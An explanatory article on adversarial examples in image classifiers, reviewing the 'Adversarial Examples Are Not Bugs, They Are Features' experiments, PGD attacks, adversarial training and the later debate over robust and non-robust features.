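# Adversarial examples as features: how people and machine-learning models use different patterns in the same data

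## What is a feature, and what is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person sees no relevant difference. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "truck". A lecture slide by the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry shows a typical case. A classifier labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with a score of 91%. With a very faint pattern added, the photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it "airplane" with a score of 99%.

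Researchers have studied adversarial images since 2013, and for some years most of them treated the images' effect as a defect of the models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the faint pattern in these images is often real evidence about the label that people do not use. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "feature" and "small change" mean, and both terms have exact definitions.

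### What a classifier learns from labelled pictures

Suppose someone wants to train a neural network to tell dogs from cats. They collect thousands of photographs and label each one correctly. The network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it computes a score for "dog" and a score for "cat" for each photograph. A second formula, the loss, turns those scores and the correct label into one number, which is large when the correct label scored low. Standard training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average loss over the photographs.

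Training adjusts the network only to lower its average loss. The loss falls when the network learns to respond to pointed ears, but it falls just as well when the network responds to the lawn behind the animal (if most of the dogs in the collection were outdoors) or to a faint pattern in fur texture that no person has ever looked for. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". People know that ears are part of the animal and the lawn is not, but the loss formula doesn't include that distinction.

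Most of the evidence comes from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes such as frog, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Ilyas and colleagues used a subset of ImageNet that they regrouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

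### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an input x and returns a number. The brightness of the top left pixel is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of all the pixels with weights that look random to anyone. How furry an image looks is also a feature, if one can compute it. For convenience, they rescale every feature so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. They also keep to two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one (dogs, say) and −1 for the other.

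A feature is useful, or more exactly ρ-useful for some positive number ρ, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so the formula requires the feature to point toward the correct label more than away from it, by a margin of at least ρ. For example, if a feature is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 90% of the photographs, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the feature is 0.8-useful.

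Now let an attacker change the image. Write δ for the change and Δ(x) for the set of changes that the rules allow on image x. A feature is robust (γ-robustly useful, for a positive γ) if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

"Inf" means the lowest value that the attacker can reach. The formula is the same average as before, but taken after the attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each image. If the allowed changes can flip the feature from right to wrong in a tenth of the images, it still agrees with the label in 80% of them. The average drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and the feature still counts as robust.

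A useful, non-robust feature passes the test of usefulness but fails the test under attack for every γ of zero or more. In other words, the average goes negative. Say the attacker can flip the feature in any photograph they like. It was right 90% of the time on untouched images, and now it is wrong every time, so the average is −1. A model that relies on it gains accuracy on ordinary photographs and hands the attacker a lever. (The definition is somewhat looser than the idea behind it, an objection that Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, takes up.)

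In this framework, a classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs "dog" if the sum is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Standard training sets the weights according to how useful the features are and does not use the second formula.

### How small is a small change?

Everything above depends on Δ(x), the set of allowed changes. Researchers define this set with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a perturbation budget, written ε.

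A digital colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The L-infinity norm of a change to the image is the largest amount by which any one value changes. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 under this norm is 8/255, which lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls 8/255 the standard budget, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) uses it in its benchmark protocol.

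The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. Ilyas and colleagues mostly used an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads that budget evenly moves each value by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps out of 255. The attacker could instead change a single value by 127 steps, which would exceed the L-infinity budget. Both norms are stand-ins for whether two images look the same to people, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) left better notions of similarity to future work.

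### Finding the change

Trying every allowed change is out of the question, so attackers search. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With an L-infinity budget it goes like this:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, its sign indicates whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would raise the loss. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises it.
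3. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of its allowed range, then return to step 2.

*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) writes the third step as min(x + ε, max(x − ε, a)), where x is the original value and a is the value after the move. If x = 120 and ε = 8, an a of 131 becomes 128. Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 during training and 20 steps in their hardest CIFAR-10 test. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "airplane", an attacker runs the same loop but lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

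PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at different perturbed images with nearly the same loss, so they concluded that methods using only gradients were unlikely to find a much worse change. Later work usually tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks.

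### Training against the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each image by up to a set amount. It is very low for models trained in the standard way. The standard CIFAR-10 model of Ilyas and colleagues classified 95.25% of unmodified test images correctly, but only 4.49% when the attacker could change each image by up to 0.25 in L2 distance, and none when the limit was 0.5.

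Adversarial training is the main remedy. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem, with θ for the parameters and L for the loss:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part represents the attacker and searches for the change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part represents the trainer and searches for parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, keeps the original labels, and updates the parameters on the perturbed images. Relying on a non-robust feature now increases the loss overall, because the attacker turns the feature against the correct label every time, so the network has to classify images without it.

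In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, this raised robust accuracy at the 0.5 budget from zero to 70.90%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell to 90.83%. At the harder 8/255 budget, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% in 2017. Their model was 87.3% accurate on unmodified images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) are between 27% and 64% accurate under attack at this budget. Those that could be matched directly with a standard model of the same architecture are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate than that model on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* leaves out some stronger models, including one from 2023 listed at 71.1% in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a partial leaderboard.

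### Explanations before 2019

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another trained separately, even if the second model has a different architecture or was trained on different pictures. This property, called transfer, shaped the early debate. Christian Szegedy and co-workers reported both adversarial examples and transfer in 2013. An explanation of adversarial examples ought to account for transfer too.

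Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks, perhaps together with overfitting, the fitting of accidents in the training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave much like a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the linear model's total rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the total rises by about 96 × m. Moving 96 values with average-sized weights from one end of their range to the other would have the same effect, yet here each value moves by only about 3% of its range. The paper also argued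 that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues had good but limited evidence for their linear account. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one step along the sign of the gradient made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, though the step was large, at a quarter of the pixel range. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from each model's own quirks. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that networks are more nonlinear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear account also doesn't explain why the weights point where they do. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell 3s from 7s, the most damaging perturbation did not look to a person as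 if it was related to those digits, even though the model had learned its weights from them.

Later explanations appealed to geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved that any model with the same error rate on this task must have errors about as close as those the search found, because in high dimensions even a small region of the sphere lies close to almost every point on it. In 500 dimensions with a 1% error rate,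 the average distance from a random point to the nearest error cannot exceed roughly 0.10.

It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) attributes adversarial examples to the many directions that lead away from the thin region where real images lie. Other researchers proved that every classifier has adversarial examples if the data are spread widely enough, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a later proof that they are avoidable when each class is confined to a small enough region. Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that geometry alone did not explain how close the errors were on MNIST. They could construct a set of errors covering 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59, while a network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average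 distance of only 1.3.

In his slides, Mądry groups these accounts as "aberrations" and identifies the belief behind them, that a better model would not have this sensitivity. Goodfellow and colleagues described it as a flaw that researchers had an opportunity to fix, and hoped for training methods that produce more stable models. Those who suspected overfitting expected stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) to help. For the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues saw no remedy except reducing ordinary errors. Many researchers also thought they could pursue robustness separately from accuracy.

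The CIFAR-10 figures don't fit this explanation well, because the more accurate model had no robust accuracy. Transfer doesn't fit it well either. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay, compares adversarial examples to bugs in a hastily written program that passes its tests but fails on cases they didn't cover. That would adequately explain one model's errors, but not why the same adversarial examples fool separately trained models, since separately written programs seldom have the same bug.

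## How was it shown that adversarial perturbations carry real information about labels?

Ilyas and colleagues suspected that separately trained networks share weaknesses because they learn the same non-robust features from the same kind of data. To test this, they changed the training data but not the training method. If the faint pattern that makes one network classify a dog as a cat is real evidence of cats, a new network should be able to learn from such patterns alone and then recognise ordinary photographs of cats. If the pattern is only a quirk of the first network, the new one should learn nothing useful from it.

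"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes experiments that used standard training to train new networks on each of four altered training sets, then tested them on the unmodified test images. One set keeps robust features, another removes them, and the other two look mislabelled to people.

### A training set with the non-robust features removed

For the first set, Ilyas and colleagues wanted every feature that an adversarially trained model uses to stay exactly as useful as before, and every other feature to be useless. In the notation above, the average of y · f(x) over the new set should equal its old value if the model uses f, and zero otherwise.

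Nobody has a list of a photograph's features, so nobody can edit them directly. But a neural network computes its own list. The network here was a ResNet-50, a widely used design with 50 layers. Its second-to-last layer turns an image x into a series of numbers, its activations, and the last layer only multiplies these by weights and adds them up. The activations, written g(x), are therefore the model's features in the sense defined earlier. The procedure for one training image, say a frog, was this:

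1. Pick another training image at random, without regard to its label. Say it is a truck.
2. Adjust the pixels of the truck image by gradient descent so that its activations g, in the adversarially trained model, come as close as possible to those of the frog image. On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps. The total change had no limit, as long as every pixel value stayed valid.
3. Store the result with the label "frog".

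Starting from a random image makes the features that the robust model does not measure useless for predicting the label. Those features of the truck image should stay roughly as they were, and since the next frog may start from a ship or a horse, they have no connection with the label "frog". This assumes that adjusting the measured features does not change the others, which can only be approximately true.

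Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure with the activations of a standard model instead of a robust one, as a control. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the attacker's budget in L2 distance:

| Training | Unmodified images | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
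| Standard, on the robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was never attacked during training, yet at the smaller budget it withstood about ten times as many attacks as the one in the first row. Weak attacks often inflate robust accuracy figures, so the team also tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and an attack with a different loss function. Neither lowered the accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

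The network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the loss came from ordinary overfitting and part from distribution shift, a difference between the training and test images. At the 0.25 budget, the network was 77% accurate on its altered training images, 62% on new images altered in the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images.

The control shows that rewriting images by gradient descent does not by itself make networks trained on them robust. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the altered images did not just encode the first network's weights.

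The same six researchers later used the robust set as a counterexample in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), their reply to comments on the paper. Researchers had blamed adversarial examples on standard ingredients of deep learning, such as the training algorithm, the ResNet design or having more parameters than data. The network trained on the robust set had all of these ingredients and was still fairly robust, so none of them is enough to make a network vulnerable regardless of its training data.

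The images in the control set mostly still look like their starting images, so a person sees a truck with the label "frog". A network trained on them nevertheless classified 87.68% of the ordinary test images correctly, an early sign that a network can learn the classes from something people don't see. However, the procedure matched a whole layer of activations and put no limit on how much an image could change, so its images, unlike those in the next two sets, aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

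### A dog labelled "cat"

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard classifier. For each training image, they then chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the classifier assign that class, keeping the perturbation's L2 norm within 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on restricted ImageNet. They stored the perturbed image with the target class as its label in place of the true one.

For example, an attack might change a photograph of a dog so that a standard classifier confidently labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog and would call the new label a mistake. The robust features also still indicate "dog", because no change within the allowed size can reverse them on average. Some of the non-robust features the classifier relies on must therefore now indicate "cat".

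The two sets differ only in how they assign the target.

In the random-label set, the target class is drawn at random. The pictures labelled "cat" therefore show dogs, ships, frogs, trucks and the other classes in about equal numbers, and only about one in ten shows a real cat. Robust features, such as looking like a dog, are no evidence for or against any label, and only the non-robust features are correlated with it.

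In the shifted-label set, the target for each image is always the next class in the list, so on CIFAR-10 every dog is labelled "frog" and every picture labelled "frog" looks like a dog. The robust features predict the labels in this training set very well, but a network that learns from them will call ordinary dogs "frog" at test time and get almost everything wrong. The non-robust features also predict the training labels, and only they predict the correct labels on ordinary images.

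Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on both sets, with these results on unmodified test images and their true labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The comparison is less simple for restricted ImageNet, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it was built from are dog breeds. If all 203 are equally common in the test images, a program that always answers "dog" will be right 58% of the time. But a network wouldn't learn to do that from either altered set, because the random labels are spread evenly over the nine classes, and no picture of a dog is labeled "dog" in the shifted set.

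A person would say that about nine in ten labels in the random-label set are wrong. A network trained on that set still classifies most ordinary photographs correctly, and it learned to recognize cats mainly from the perturbations.

### Why the shifted labels are stronger evidence

The random-label result does not rule out learning from robust features. An attack can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly, and many small shifts in the same direction may be enough for a model to learn from.

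Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a single feature, f(x), that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attacker can move it by at most 0.1, the feature is robust, because its value for a cat never drops below 0.9. Each image is then randomly assigned a new label t, which is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Before the attack, the average of t · f(x) is zero, because half of the cats are labeled "dog" and half of the dogs are labeled "cat". The attack moves each image's feature by 0.1 toward its assigned label, which raises the average to 0.1. The feature is now weakly correlated with the assigned label, so a network could learn the correct rule from it without using any non-robust feature.

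With shifted labels, every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat". The average starts at −1, and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A network that learned from this feature would learn the rule backwards and fail on ordinary images. The same holds for any robust feature in the two-class case, since by definition no allowed change can reverse the sign of its average. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from features whose sign the attack did reverse.

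The loophole is real but limited. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on the random-label set to robust features, but found no sign of the effect in the shifted-label set.

The shifted labels also allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of feature, because a network's answers show which kind it followed. Ilyas and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 network again, counting an answer as correct if it was the next class in the list instead of the true one. The network was right on only 16.2% of the test images by that count, against 43.7% with the true labels. Two rules fitted its training data, one based on patterns people can see and one based on patterns they can't, and the network mostly learned the second.

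As a further check, the researchers built the sets with an adversarially trained model instead of the standard one. A small attack usually doesn't change such a model's answer, so the perturbations can't add much evidence for the target class. The new network's accuracy on the true labels fell to 25.2% for random labels and 5.8% for shifted ones. In the shifted case, it gave the next class in the list for 65.5% of the test images, so it had learned the visible rule. Mislabelled pictures of dogs therefore aren't enough to teach a network about cats unless the perturbations come from a model that relies on non-robust features.

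The team may have tuned its networks to the test images. They searched over learning rates and other settings without a suitable separate set of images for choosing among them, since accuracy on a held-out part of a mislabelled set is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary images. However, they reported accuracy at the end of training, not at its highest point. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test images for the same ten classes, where accuracy was 55% for the random-label network and 44% for the shifted-label one. The first figure is lower than on the original test images and the second is unchanged, so tuning to the original images can't explain much of the result.

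Other researchers have reproduced the result. Three months after the paper appeared, the online journal Distill published comments by invited researchers. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commentators, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the experiments on mislabelled images, and that no attempt at replication failed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 62.0% for the random labels and 33.4% for the shifted labels.

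Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, rebuilt the shifted-label set with a smaller network and larger perturbation budgets. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the new network gave the true class for 33.2% of test images and the shifted class for 27.3%. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it gave the true class for 23.7% and the shifted class for 40.4%. A network following only the visible rule would give the true class for just a few per cent of images, so the network learned something about the true classes from the perturbations in both cases. But whether a network relies more on the perturbations or on what people see evidently depends on the attack and the training.

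### How shared features explain transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, then two networks trained separately on photographs of cats and dogs will probably learn some of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses those shared features will fool both networks. Florian Tramèr and co-workers found in 2017 that the directions in which different models are vulnerable overlap considerably. Ilyas and colleagues propose that shared features cause this overlap.

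This account predicts more than transfer itself. Some architectures should be better than others at learning the non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses. Those architectures should learn more from a shifted-label set built with a ResNet-50. When trained on ordinary data, they should also be fooled more often by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. After training on the shifted-label set, the networks had between 25% and 50% accuracy on ordinary test images. Adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of the same five architectures between 60% and 100% of the time. The architectures that learned more from the shifted-label set were also fooled more often by the adversarial examples.

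The relation also held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network output the exact class the attacker wanted. This stricter criterion matters because a perturbation could cause a wrong answer merely by damaging the image. It is harder to explain why both networks would output "cat" unless the perturbation contains something that both use as evidence of a cat.

The experiment covered only five architectures and doesn't identify the features they share. Nakkiran added a sixth data point by constructing adversarial examples that hardly ever transfer. A network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes, and Engstrom and colleagues report that this result falls on the same trend line. This supports their explanation of transfer, but it also means that some adversarial examples contain no useful features.

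### Two possible worlds

Engstrom and colleagues present the experiments as a way to decide between two explanations of adversarial examples, which they call World 1 and World 2.

In World 1, a network is sensitive to directions unrelated to the classes. For example, a classifier might put a very large weight w on a feature f that is useless for classifying natural images. If f is close to zero on ordinary photographs, the classifier can still be accurate on them. But an attacker can choose the label by making f slightly positive or slightly negative. If w = 1,000, changing f by 0.01 changes the classifier's total by 10. A better training method might remove this bug without reducing accuracy.

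In World 2, the network is sensitive to directions that help it classify ordinary images. The perturbation that makes the network label the dog a "cat" is related to real cats, so a network that ignored it would also lose evidence about them.

An attack on a single network looks the same in both worlds, but training a new network on the mislabelled images gives different results in each. In World 1, the new network would learn to rely on f, because f predicts the labels perfectly in its training set. Since f is useless on ordinary photographs, the network would do no better than chance on them after training on random labels. After training on shifted labels it would do worse than chance, because the only other pattern it could learn is the visible rule, which gives wrong answers on ordinary photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was actually 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with shifted labels,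 so the perturbations that PGD finds must be at least partly of the World 2 kind.

This result means that overfitting can't fully explain adversarial examples, because features that a network had learned from chance patterns in its training images would not help a second network classify new images. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that high-dimensional geometry can't fully explain adversarial examples in practice, since adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on the same images. They accept that networks are easier to attack because they are nearly linear, but point out that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

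They see less conflict with a theory by Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers, who showed in a simple mathematical setting that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. If a robust classifier can't use the non-robust features, it can learn less from each image, so it will need more images.

One of the Distill commentators, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network learns from the mislabelled images because they pass on what the first network had learned, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that the images can't be passing on the first network's weights, since the experiment works across architectures, so they must be passing on its features, as the original hypothesis held. Their example is a mediocre classifier that labels any green picture a "frog". A new network trained on those labels will also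 associate green with frogs, and will recognise some real frogs because frogs often sit on green backgrounds. If green had nothing to do with frogs, the new network would still have learned the association, but it wouldn't have helped on real photographs. Distillation therefore explains how the second network gets the features, but they are useful on new images only because of patterns in the data.

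The experiments also partly address a flaw in the formal definition of useful, non-robust features. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* pointed out that a feature can meet the definition even if its usefulness and its fragility come from different parts. Such a feature could be the sum of a useful, robust part and a useless part that an attacker can change at will. Engstrom and colleagues concede this, but note that the attack used to make the shifted-label set would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the set would learn to associate it with the wrong label. Since the real networks did well on ordinary images, the features they learned can't all have been of this kind.

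### What the researchers did not claim

The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper suggests that no adversarial example is a bug. Their central claim, that networks are vulnerable because they respond to features that help them on new images, is nearly as strong. Many readers took the paper that way, but Ilyas and colleagues are more cautious in a footnote. Engstrom and colleagues later listed two claims they had not meant to make.

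"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" does not claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. The researchers agree that overfitting and high-dimensional geometry can produce them, as theorists had already proved for some cases. They argue that even if every bug were fixed, a network would still be vulnerable as long as it relied on useful, non-robust features. That conclusion requires only that some adversarial examples work through such features, which the experiments with mislabelled training sets establish. The experiments can't settle how large that share is, because a network could learn from a training set in which only some of the perturbations were informative.

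The experiments also don't show that the data alone make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. A dataset may contain useful, non-robust features that a given network never learns, and perhaps only some architectures can learn the ones that make a network vulnerable. The robust set shows that changing only the data can make a network more robust, but changing only the network might do so too.

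### A human notion of error

The dog image labelled "cat" helped a new network recognise real cats, which makes it harder to say in what sense the first network was wrong about that image. The image contained evidence for both "dog" and "cat", and both kinds of evidence are reliable on ordinary photographs. People see only the evidence for "dog", and the training loss gives no reason to prefer it.

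Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon" because whether a feature counts as robust depends on the set of allowed changes, Δ(x), and people choose that set to contain changes that look negligible to them. They give an exact analysis of a simplified problem with two bell-shaped clusters, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one that suits the data.

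The same reasoning applies to methods for explaining a classifier's decisions. Some favour explanations that look sensible to people, for instance by smoothing the map of pixels that influenced the answer. If the classifier partly relied on patterns that mean nothing to people, such a method hides part of the basis for its decision. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people while the model depends on these patterns, and that changing this requires building human preferences into training. On their account, a standard classifier that calls the perturbed dog a "cat" is using evidence as it was trained to, and its answer is wrong only by a human standard of similarity that the training didn't include.

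## Are all adversarial examples features, or are some only errors of one model?

The experiments with mislabelled images don't establish how many adversarial examples carry evidence about the label, or whether "feature" is the right word for what the second network learns. Several of the Distill commentators ran their own experiments on these questions, and later work has added measurements.

### An attack that avoids shared features

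Nakkiran wanted adversarial examples that contained no useful features. Suppose an attacker uses PGD to make a network label a dog "airplane". Pictures of airplanes usually include blue sky, so the gradient will tend to make the dog slightly bluer, which will also push other networks toward "airplane". But the gradient probably also includes directions that affect only the network under attack. An attack that used only those directions would exploit a quirk of that network.

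To separate the two, Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten more ResNet-18 networks from different random starting weights. Ordinary PGD lowers L(f, x, t), the loss of the target network f on image x for the attacker's class t. The modified attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the correct class. If the dog turns bluer, the ten networks become less sure that it is a dog and the second term rises. The attack therefore has to look for a change that makes f answer "airplane" while the others go on answering "dog".

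Nakkiran then tested the resulting examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, counting a success only if the model predicted the attacker's target class. The last two columns of the table come from repeating the shifted-label experiment with each kind of attack.

| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Trained on the examples: true labels | Trained on the examples: shifted labels |
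|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack works about as well as PGD on its target model, but it works on almost no other models. A network trained on its examples learns the rule that people see in the pictures (for example, every dog has the label that comes after "dog" in the list), and it identifies the true classes less often than it would by guessing. These examples are adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit a flaw in one trained model rather than a pattern in the data.

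Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, which is consistent with their claim that some adversarial examples work through useful features. They argued against a stronger reading, that ordinary PGD examples are mostly bugs with a trace of useful features. If that were so, they argued, a network trained on the shifted-label set would mainly follow the visible rule, but theirs had mainly followed the true classes. When Nakkiran used an ordinary L-infinity attack (10 steps of PGD at 8/255), however, the network did mainly follow the visible rule, so the argument from the original set-up doesn't extend to that attack.

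Nakkiran pointed out, by relabelling the shifted-label set, that the useful part of ordinary PGD perturbations is strong enough to mislead a network trained on them. In that set, an image of class y perturbed towards class y + 1 has the label y + 1, and the network learns to answer y for test images of class y. Subtracting one from every label gives each training image its correct label y, but the network then learns to answer y − 1 for the same test images. An attacker who could imperceptibly alter every training image could therefore teach a network to call cats "bird" and dogs "deer" without changing any labels. Based on the original figures, this would work for 43.7% of test images.

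### Fragile networks from robust data

The modified attack finds bugs in networks trained on photographs, which also contain non-robust features. Nakkiran's second example uses data without such features. The task is to tell all-white CIFAR-sized images from all-black ones, with white pixels set to +1 and black pixels to −1. Random noise shifts each value by up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

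A program can solve this task by averaging the values and checking the sign. Every value of a noisy white image is at least 0.9, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget below 0.9 can't bring the average down to zero. The average is therefore a very robust feature. Yet when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost all test images.

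The wrong labels make the network vulnerable. When a white image labelled "black" sits among near-identical white images labelled "white", the network can fit them all only if its output changes very steeply between them, and the attacker uses that steepness. Early in training, the network has learned only the simple rule, and Nakkiran found that stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. Nakkiran also found that the vulnerability required noise in both the pixels and the labels.

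*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) treats the same mechanism more generally. If the representation of the data is suitable, no classifier can fit the wrong labels, and the best classifier available is both accurate and robust. An unsuitable representation lets a classifier fit every wrong label and stay accurate on new examples while becoming easy to attack. On MNIST, networks with zero training error became more vulnerable as the share of wrong labels grew. The paper offers this as a partial explanation for the vulnerability of networks trained on real data, which always contains some wrong labels or at least some odd examples.

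Adversarial examples can occur even without wrong labels. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that networks with randomly drawn weights have them too. These networks haven't been trained on any data, so their sensitivity can't come from patterns in data. The proof relies on most of these networks being almost linear over large regions, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in 2014. The result is less informative about trained networks, whose weights aren't random.

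Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the squares as a demonstration of something theorists had already proved possible. They also noted that standard training on the squares gives a robust network without the label noise and overfitting, which they took as support for their own view that the training data still matter.

### Is the definition empty?

Nakkiran considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, so he did not use it to argue that the squares have no such features. He argues that under this definition, every dataset has non-robust features, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all the data.

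We can build one using the squares. The average brightness of an image is a robust feature. We define a second feature that equals it on every image the task can produce and has the opposite sign on all others. The two are equally useful on ordinary images. But an attacker can reverse the second feature by pushing just one value slightly outside its normal range, because the task can't produce the resulting image. The second feature meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, though we learn nothing about black and white squares from it.

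This criticism seems right about the formal definition. Goh made a different criticism, about features that mix a useful part with a fragile one, but the answer Engstrom and colleagues gave to Goh also applies here. They said they had built the framework mainly to describe and predict their experiments. Those experiments involve only features that networks actually learn. The twin of average brightness can be defined mathematically, but nothing suggests that training would find it.

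One fix is to build that restriction into the definition. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024), for instance, counts as features only the possible outputs of the neurons just before a network's final layer. Whether a dataset contains non-robust features then depends on a family of networks as well as on the data. Engstrom and colleagues had already made a similar concession, that perhaps only some architectures can learn these features.

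### How much came from robust features?

Goh's leakage test measures how much a network trained on the random-label set can learn from slight changes to robust features alone.

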